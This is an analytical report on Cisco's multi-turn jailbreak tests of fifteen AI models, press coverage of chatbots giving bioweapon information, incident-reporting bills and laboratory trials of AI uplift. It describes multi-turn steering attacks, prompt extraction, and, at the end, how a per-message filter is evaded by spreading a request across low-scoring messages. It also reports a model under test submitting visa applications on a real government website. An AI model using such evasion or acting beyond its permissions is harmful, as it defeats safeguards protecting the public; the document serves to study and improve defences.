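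Cisco's team chose its prompts partly for variety and partly because they had high success rates as attacks. It deliberately included difficult prompts on sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, since developers learn little from a test that every model passes. But because the prompts were selected this way, a success rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of malicious users would succeed, and Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates that way.

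The selection can also distort comparisons between models. If Cisco found its prompts by attacking certain models, those models will tend to look weaker than equally flawed models whose flaws nobody has found yet. Conley and Chang don't say which models the team used to build the collection.

The two tests also did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be unusable but would get a perfect score in both, so it is hard to tell whether a low rate reflects good judgement or excessive caution.

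### Grading

*Proprietary Problems* does not describe how Cisco graded the replies, and it leaves the mix of human and automated grading and the level of agreement between graders outside its scope. Conley and Chang used the company's existing labels for whether each attack had met its objective and did not recheck them. They ask readers not to treat the rates as an absolute measure of harm.

Readers therefore can't tell how many of the successes would have been useful to an attacker in practice. Grading errors that affect all models equally would leave the comparisons between them mostly intact, but some errors might affect certain models more than others. For example, a grader might judge long, confident replies more severely than short ones, and models differ in how they write.

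### Too few attacks on each subject

Among subjects with at least 50 attacks across all 15 models, success rates in conversation ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to get a model to reveal its hidden instructions, succeeded 41.33% of the time.

These figures rest on few attempts. For murder, the test made 75 attacks, five on each of the 15 models, and 46 succeeded. If the attacks are independent, that success rate has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

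With five attacks, the only possible results are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A model that gives way to 20% of attacks has about a one-in-three chance of resisting all five and appearing perfectly safe. Conley and Chang therefore treat the results for one model on one subject as suggestions for further testing. If Cisco had published a biology rate for each model based on five attacks, the rates would have been too imprecise to show whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was safer.

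The single-turn test has more data on each model, but its highest rates across the 15 models were for content that has little to do with weapons, namely hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). A model's overall rate therefore partly reflects how readily it produces profanity.

Cisco also sorted its multi-turn attacks into five families by the attacker's general approach, leaving out a sixth because it had too few attacks. The average success rate across all models ranged from 20.04% for the least effective family to 29.89% for the most effective. Within each family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

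Conley and Chang conclude that a model's overall rate can hide a particular weakness and that developers should test each attack family separately. The wide spread between models within each family is weak evidence for this. The most and least vulnerable models already differ by about 80 points overall, so a similar gap would appear in each family even if each model were equally vulnerable to all five. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, for example, did badly in all of them. A model that did well in four families and badly in the fifth would be better evidence. With an average of about 93 attacks per model in each family, only large weaknesses of that kind could be distinguished from chance.

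### Recommendations

Conley and Chang recommend three practices to organisations that develop or use AI models:

- With every new model, publish the multi-turn success rate for each of the five families.
- Hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most effective single-message techniques or the three weakest types of content.
- Have people review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction.

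Eight of the 15 models exceeded the 15-point limit. Five of those eight had higher rates in conversation: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and both Grok settings. The other three are Amazon models.

This rule detects disagreement between two tests, which is only loosely related to danger. It would flag Nova 2 Lite for review, even though that model had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would pass Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate more than quadrupled in conversation. It would also pass a model against which 60% of attacks succeeded in both tests, though a limit on the multi-turn rate would catch that case.

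The 3-point limit may also be too strict for the data. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the margin of 2.11 points for Nova Lite, but that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts. If a type of content had 200 of those prompts and a 27.5% success rate, its margin would be about 6 points. Developers would sometimes have to hold a release because of chance alone, although using the same prompts each time would reduce the problem.

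Publishing the rates separately is the most useful of the three ideas, because a combined score can hide what the study set out to show. Sambamoorthy and colleagues describe Cisco's leaderboard as averaging a model's resistance in the two tests and rating a score of 85% or more "Excellent". With the May figures, GPT-5.4 would average about 86% and be rated "Excellent", although nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Users can still open each model's entry on the leaderboard to see the two results separately.

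Conley and Chang also want developers to disclose how settings such as reasoning affect safety. They suggest that buyers ask for both rates or commission independent multi-turn tests before approving a model.

Other organisations have begun to publish comparable results. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a safety index that includes its own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, which Cisco's rates do not cover.

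### Testing rules in the United States and the European Union

Conley and Chang observe that official guidance calls for adversarial testing, which imitates an attacker, but doesn't specify what kind of interaction the tests should cover. SiliconANGLE wrote that the rules don't specify how many turns a test must include. Conley and Chang name two main examples.

The first is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST released the voluntary framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that the agency is revising version 1.0. This is partly because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page. That instruction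 doesn't concern how to test chatbots.

NIST also has a draft Cyber AI Profile, dated December 2025, which connects AI risk management with its general cybersecurity guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* that the profile is intended for a broad range of organisations that develop or use AI, or want to defend against attacks that use it.

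In November 2026 the agency released another draft, which classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. It focuses on agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as write text. NIST (2026) presents the classification as a common language for future standards and is accepting comments until 18 December. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the draft calls AI "super intelligence", a term federal agencies adopted after an executive order in September.

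The second example, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, will be binding. It sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A general chatbot does not fall into that class merely because someone could misuse it. Conley and Chang do not discuss the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA. When the EU approved the delay, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work was continuing on the European standards meant to help companies with matters such as risk management and cybersecurity. Those standards could still specify multi-turn tests.

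SiliconANGLE suggested that, on a strict reading, the single-turn scores most developers publish would not satisfy any of these frameworks, but that goes further than Cisco's evidence. If a rule doesn't specify the number of turns, a developer can argue that a single-turn test is enough, and nobody can breach a voluntary framework. Cisco's figures are a good reason for regulators to ask for multi-turn tests, but they don't create a duty to run them.

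### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells a service, AI Defense, that addresses the problem its study describes. The service tests customers' AI systems for weaknesses and provides filters for systems in use. In the blog post about the study, Conley and Chang write that if no base model can withstand repeated attempts, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". They add that the findings are meant to inform capabilities like those in AI Defense.

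Chang also writes product announcements for Cisco. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the service would use one of Anthropic's models to devise attacks on customers' systems. Anthropic, whose models did comparatively well in the May study, has become a supplier to Cisco's testing business. The announcement came more than five months after the study, and nothing in either document suggests that the relationship affected the results.

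Cisco tested the models without their usual filters and chose prompts that had worked before. It had good technical reasons for both choices, but both tend to produce high rates, which help to sell filters. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Conley and Chang disclose most of the limits that a critic would raise. But outside researchers would need the prompts and the grading method to find out how much these choices affected the results, and *Proprietary Problems* contains neither a full set of prompts nor a description of the grading. Withholding harmful prompts is reasonable, but Cisco could describe its grading without helping an attacker.

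Some of Cisco's claims also go beyond its data. In the blog post, Conley and Chang write that wide gaps between the two tests were more common among developers that publicly emphasise new capabilities, and narrow gaps among those that emphasise safety. Cybersecurity Dive called this one of the study's most significant findings. The May study covers only five companies, and Conley and Chang don't explain how they judged each company's emphasis. The gap also varies between models from the same company. Grok's was 54 points without reasoning and 19 points with it, although xAI's priorities were the same.

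The five developers did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked them for comment.

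## What was reported in July 2026

The Wall Street Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It was mainly about how ChatGPT had answered people who asked about poisons and biological weapons. The Cisco finding seems to have been a smaller part of the article, since several outlets left Cisco out of their summaries. The details below are second-hand, taken from summaries of the article.

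The fullest account of the Cisco finding is two sentences in The Next Web. The publication reported that the researchers gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. It also gave Amy Chang's view that no model is completely safe from a persistent enough user.

Chang's statement covers every model, so a test of three chatbots can't prove it. It is consistent with the May study, in which no model resisted every attack, and even a small chance of success adds up over enough independent attempts. The statement would be equally true of a model that gives a forbidden answer in 1% of conversations and one that does so in 1 in 10,000, but the difference matters a great deal in practice. A user would need 69 conversations with the first model for an even chance of success and about 6,900 with the second, which would give the company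 far more time to notice and close the account.

### What Cisco has not made public

Cisco does not seem to have published its biological tests. Searches of the web, news sites and preprint archives in early December 2026 found no Cisco publication on biology. The press reports also leave out

- the version of each chatbot,
- the number of conversations the researchers tried, and how many succeeded,
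- who or what judged the answers, and what counted as a success,
- whether biologists checked the answers,
- whether the researchers tested the finished products or the bare models behind them.

Whether Cisco tested products or bare models is especially important in biology, because developers run extra classifiers on that subject. ChatGPT is a product name, which suggests that the researchers used the finished service, but journalists often write "ChatGPT" when they mean any OpenAI model. Claude and Gemini are names for both products and models. In May, Cisco had tested bare models.

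The version matters because models with similar names can behave very differently, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini did in May. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, so the finding about ChatGPT may describe a model the company was already replacing.

"Information about biological weapons" is also a very broad description. It could mean the history of an abandoned government programme, which any encyclopedia covers, or practical instructions. Some headline writers assumed the second meaning. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, wrote of "bioweapon recipes", but neither The Next Web nor CybersecAsia used the word "recipes" for what the researchers obtained.

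The Next Web mentions, in the paragraph after the Cisco finding, that biology and terrorism experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers to be accurate. Those experts were reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with its users, not Cisco's results.

### The 88% figure

The Next Web reported in its headline that no AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries and that "Attack success rates hit 88%." The article gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models. Both figures come from Cisco's May study, where they cover many kinds of harmful requests.

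The higher figure, 88.30% before rounding, is the multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and the lower one is for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither model is among the three chatbots in the July finding.

Conley and Chang give no success rate for biology in the text of the May study. If they ran their usual five attacks on Grok in that subject, the rate could not have been 88%, because five attacks can only produce multiples of 20%.

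An overall success rate is a poor substitute for the missing biology rate, because rates in May varied widely by subject. Developers guard biology more heavily than most subjects, so attacks on finished products probably succeed less often there than the overall rates suggest. For bare models, the biology rate could be higher or lower than the overall rate, because much of the extra protection lies outside the model.

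The two findings are easy to confuse because both come from Cisco, involve Chang and concern multi-turn conversations. None of the reports gives a success rate that Cisco measured in its biological tests, so any percentage attached to the July finding needs its own source.

### What "within five turns" means

The number five describes the length of a conversation and doesn't show how often the researchers succeeded. The table shows three invented tests of the same chatbot, each with 100 conversations.

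| Invented test | Most turns allowed | Conversations with a forbidden answer by turn 5 | Conversations with a forbidden answer by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | not tested |
| B | 5 | 90 | not tested |
| C | 20 | 10 | 60 |

After any of these tests, the researchers could truthfully report that they had obtained forbidden information within five turns. In test A the chatbot provided it in only 1 conversation out of 100, while in test B it did so in nearly all of them. In test C that statement would be true of the quickest successes but would omit that most took longer.

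Success against three chatbots could reflect either a low or a high success rate per conversation. If each conversation has a 1% chance of success, researchers who hold 300 conversations with each chatbot have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once against all three. If each conversation has a 90% chance, they have a 73% chance of succeeding against all three with one conversation each. Cisco hasn't published the number of conversations, which would help to distinguish these cases.

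Counting the turns in a successful conversation also leaves out the failed attempts before it. A tester might abandon 20 conversations after five turns each, then succeed on the fourth turn of the next, having sent 104 messages in total. A company that monitors accounts could have spotted the tester during the 20 failed conversations.

The five-turn figure may be a finding or a limit the researchers set. If they stopped every conversation after five turns, no success could have taken longer, and the chatbots might have revealed more had the conversations continued. If the researchers were free to continue, five may be the length of their slowest success or of a typical one. CybersecAsia's wording, "about five conversational turns", sounds more like a typical length than a strict limit, but it could be loose paraphrasing.

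In Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models, each conversation lasted five to ten exchanges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. If the July study used the same lengths, its successes came in the first half of the longest conversations. Cisco's May study had about 4.8 attacks per conversation, which would fit a limit of around five turns if each attack was a single reply.

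Other researchers also use five turns as a standard length. Conley and Chang cite one study that measured models' vulnerability after five turns, and another in which an automated tester succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns. The second result is more informative than the July finding because it includes a success rate. The July tests may also have had a preset limit, but Cisco would have to confirm that.

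The press reports don't define a turn, either. If Cisco counted each message as a turn, rather than each message and its reply, five turns would contain only two complete exchanges.

### ChatGPT users who asked about weapons

The investigation also reported that hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, according to Pearl's (2026) Gizmodo article, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*.

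The summaries differ on what "hundreds" refers to. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a South Korean news report, mentions hundreds of enquiries, which could have come from fewer people. Either way, the figure includes only cases that somebody noticed.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some of these users received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow. The experts who later reviewed the exchanges called some of them "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words. The accuracy of an answer doesn't establish whether it would bring someone much closer to a working weapon. None of the other summaries gives the number of users who got workable instructions, and none supports the impression CybersecAsia's opening paragraph could leave that everyone who asked got them.

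In one respect, these cases are stronger evidence than Cisco's test, because they seem to come from ordinary use of the finished product. Pearl reads the Journal's article this way, but notes that it doesn't fully explain how the conversations came to light. The summaries don't give the length of the conversations, so the cases don't show that safeguards failed because the conversations were long. If a user got dangerous instructions on the first request, a single-turn test could have found the same weakness.

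The Decoder adds that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. The Decoder doesn't give the new rating or OpenAI's reason for the change.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of harm involving AI. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, classifies the episode as an incident that directly or indirectly caused harm, rather than as a hazard. An AI system wrote that assessment, and the OECD warns that database entries don't represent its official views. None of the press summaries identifies anyone injured with the help of the chatbots' answers.

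### Replies from the companies

Searches found no reply from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to the Cisco finding. OpenAI did respond to the Journal's wider investigation, saying that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates their safety before release. It also said it can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information, although Pearl suspects this wording is the Journal's paraphrase.

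OpenAI's reply doesn't conflict with Cisco's finding, because a company can detect and stop many attempts while a few still succeed. To answer the finding directly, OpenAI would need to say whether its safeguards flagged the researchers' conversations and, if so, whether they did so before or after ChatGPT gave the information.

### No federal duty to report

OpenAI banned the users' accounts but did not notify the authorities. The company told the Journal that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger.

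That leaves a difficult judgement to the company. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian report on the investigation, describes a user who got detailed guidance on a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents. Digi.no doesn't name the chatbot or say whether its developer called the police.

According to CybersecAsia, no US federal law requires AI companies such as OpenAI to restrict or report questions about making weapons, so each company sets its own policy.

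Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, a month before the investigation. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office.

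Developers would have seven days to report an incident after discovering it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* explains that the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. A developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* adds that the bill would protect the reports from public disclosure, so the public might learn no more about a case like this one than it does now.

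The bill concerns dangerous models more than dangerous users. If ChatGPT gave someone instructions for a weapon, OpenAI might have to tell the Commerce Department that the model had done so, depending on the thresholds the department set. But the available descriptions of the bill don't mention any duty to warn the police about a particular person.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it, and searches found no later action. By September, 11 other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Moran's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting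 Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce up to 180 days to designate the models it covers.

CybersecAsia also describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. Companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The White House has since demanded incident reports without waiting for a new law. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real government website. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how three federal agencies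 then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced AI. The visa case involved a model's own unintended actions, so it doesn't settle whether companies should also report users who ask for help with a weapon.

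## Whether such answers give real help with a weapon

A chatbot can answer a question about weapons without helping anyone to build one. Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. A tester could then report any of these results:

- The chatbot replied instead of refusing.
- The reply was about lock-picking.
- The instructions in it were correct.
- Someone who used them opened a lock that they couldn't have opened with the help of ordinary websites and videos.

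Only the fourth result is uplift. A transcript is enough to establish the first two, but a locksmith has to check the third, and the fourth requires an experiment with people, locks and a comparison group.

Cisco's July finding that three chatbots gave information about biological weapons within five turns supports at most the first two statements. None of the press reports mentions a biologist checking those answers or anyone trying to use them.

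Even a model that refuses every forbidden request could help a beginner toward making a weapon, because a long series of permitted answers about ordinary laboratory work may teach them a good deal.

### What experts got from chatbots

Three months before the Cisco finding, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen chatbot conversations shared with the newspaper by worried scientists, some of whom test models for AI companies. The chatbots, including publicly available ones, discussed several stages of a biological attack, and some suggested ways to avoid detection.

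The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Another scientist had received 8,000 words of instructions and found them partly inaccurate, but still useful to someone with bad intentions.

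These are informed opinions about whether the answers were correct and useful. They are weaker evidence of what a beginner would gain, because the people asking were experts who could recognise mistakes. But one tester, the Stanford University microbiologist David Relman, said that an unreleased model answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. A chatbot that does this could make up for some of a beginner's ignorance.

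Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said that an earlier version of Gemini had produced some of the material, that the information in it was public, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. These replies all concern the April transcripts, not Cisco's tests.

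Users can often still reach older models, which weakens the argument about them. When The New York Times asked Claude about one threat to agriculture, the current version refused and suggested switching to a previous version, which gave a detailed answer. Sanderford said the suggestion to switch was intentional because older models are less likely to give harmful information.

The argument about public information is better, but it does not account for the work of finding public sources, choosing between them and fitting them together. A chatbot may do part of that work. Measuring how much this helps requires a comparison with people who use only the internet.

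The article also describes a physician in India whom police accuse of preparing an attack with a poison. An investigator said the suspect had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, the information was already online. The case is evidence that suspects ask chatbots for help, but it doesn't show that the answers brought the physician closer to a weapon.

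### How much laboratory skill protects

Scientists who doubt the danger usually point to the work that remains after a chatbot has answered. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch, which an amateur probably could not take apart and put back together. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

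In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much trust in this barrier. They draw on the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and on past efforts to document laboratory work, to list what such a project needs to succeed. They argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

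The historical case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult technical work alone. It can't show how often people fail, since those who give up rarely leave a record. The conversations are evidence about the quality of the instructions, but finding out whether people could follow them would require a trial with beginners.

SecureBio scientists have since tried to separate the skills grouped together as tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years.

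Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which kind of misuse a critic has in mind. Jia and colleagues believe that basic skills are enough for the simplest kind of biological misuse, while Palacios was talking about making a virus. Inexperience could be a strong defence against a beginner making a virus but do little to prevent the simplest misuse.

### Trials in real laboratories

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and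 OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure. The ratio of the first rate to the second (the risk ratio) is 0.79, where 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anything from about 1.6% to 17%.

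The result is too uncertain to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% to succeed with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures, with a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and better results at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because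 they hadn't planned it in advance.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper limit of the combined estimate makes an effect that large unlikely for these tasks and models.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who could use AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people who couldn't became more convinced that it would have helped.

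OpenAI's o3, one of the available models, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But beginners who could question o3 for weeks were no more likely to finish the core tasks. A later look at the participants' records complicates what seemed the obvious explanation, that they lacked manual skill.

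*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing the planning step. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, and 41% of those 29 completed the task.

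Some of the failures therefore came from wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could well find more uplift. But the people who reached a workable plan may also have been more careful, in which case correct advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

Active Site's trial leaves out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are two large parts of a real project. The participants also practised the tasks separately and never had to combine them.

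The other laboratory study is a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees without laboratory experience a common, harmless exercise lasting about three days. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

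The pilot is more informative about how models fail. In an earlier set-up, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and a beginner may spend a long time looking for it.

### Written tests

Written tests are easier to run than laboratory trials, and recent ones have covered a wider range of people and models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In an Amazon-led study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for fictional attackers. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists to write a laboratory protocol. The AI developer Reflection reported a fourth test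 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Study | Participants | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Several mid-2025 models, or the internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 non-experts in the biology part, 527 in all | An unreleased model, or internet search | No material uplift in biology |
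| Anthropic | 28 biologists at PhD level | Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, or the internet alone | On average 4.3 critical errors out of 18 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 beginners | Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 | No statistically significant result |

The fourfold gain started from a very low level. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts average accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so beginners with AI still got most of the problems wrong. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, which suggests that beginners don't know how to use a model well or when to trust it.

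Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. That supports Cisco's broad point about refusals, although the figure is self-reported.

In the Amazon study, expert graders rated 19% of the biological plans written with AI as equivalent to expert-level instruction. But overall, the plans written with AI were not materially better than those written by people with a search engine. A model can therefore sometimes give expert-level instruction without measurably helping its users as a group.

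Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. A model with "no material uplift" may therefore still give some help. The test can detect a problem, since the same model exceeded the limit for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limit when retested.

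Anthropic's participants were much closer to experts, and those with Mythos Preview made significantly fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol, and any one of the 18 errors would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between written instructions and carrying them out.

The Beam trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material help, because it compared the two models with each other and had no group that used only the internet. If both models helped equally, the results would look the same as if neither helped. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

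*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. The fourfold gain is in correct answers to problems, while Active Site's estimate of 1.42 is for people completing physical tasks. The laboratory figure is more relevant to whether a chatbot's answers bring someone closer to a weapon, although its margin of error is wide.

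### How far models have moved on

Both laboratory studies are out of date because they used older models. Los Alamos used ChatGPT o1, from 2024. Active Site's participants mainly had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Since then, OpenAI has moved on to its GPT-6 models, and Anthropic and Google have released several generations of models.

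Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, so its assessment of Mythos 5.1 concentrated on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed up their work. OpenAI's High rating reflects a similar view of its current models. However, no published laboratory trial has tested people using the newest models.

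Automation could also reduce the manual skill a user needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and handled some breakdowns. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that a beginner could do dangerous work there.

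### What a test of safeguards would have to add

A test like Cisco's measures whether a persistent user can get past the safeguards, while Active Site's measures what people can do with models whose classifiers are off. Neither measures how much help a person gets from a model with its safeguards on, which is what matters for a chatbot sold to the public.

To measure that, researchers would need three groups working on the same harmless stand-in task. One would have the internet alone, one the finished chatbot with its safeguards, and one the same model without them. If S is the share of each group that succeeds, then

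uplift that remains = S(protected) − S(internet)

uplift that the safeguards remove = S(unprotected) − S(protected)

Suppose 6% of participants in a trial succeed with the internet alone, 8% with the protected chatbot and 14% with the unprotected model. The safeguards would have removed six of the eight points of uplift, even if every user of the protected chatbot got a forbidden answer at some point. In a different trial, the safeguards might block nearly every forbidden request but remove almost no uplift, because people learned what they needed from permitted answers.

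Gupta and colleagues add that researchers should decide before they begin who the participants represent, what the comparison group may use, which parts of the work the trial covers, how graders score it and how large a difference counts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. These would show where the safeguards make a difference and yield some information even if hardly anyone finished.

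Such a trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Three groups would total almost 1,000 people, more than six times as many as Active Site recruited.

As a cheaper first step, Cisco could ask biologists to grade the chatbots' answers from its existing conversations alongside answers that beginners had put together with a search engine, without telling the graders which were which. The grades would show whether the chatbots' answers were correct and whether they improved on public sources, but finding out whether anyone could act on them would still require laboratory work.

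## Why judging each message alone can fail over a conversation

A chatbot that refuses a direct request for dangerous information may give some of it a few turns later. This can happen when a filter scores each message separately. If the filter blocks any message with a danger score of 10 or more, and a user sends five messages that score 3 each, all five pass even though their total is 15.

If the scores are s₁ to s₅, the filter's rule is

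block if max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅) ≥ 10

The largest score stays at 3 whether the user sends five such messages or fifty, so the filter never blocks anything.

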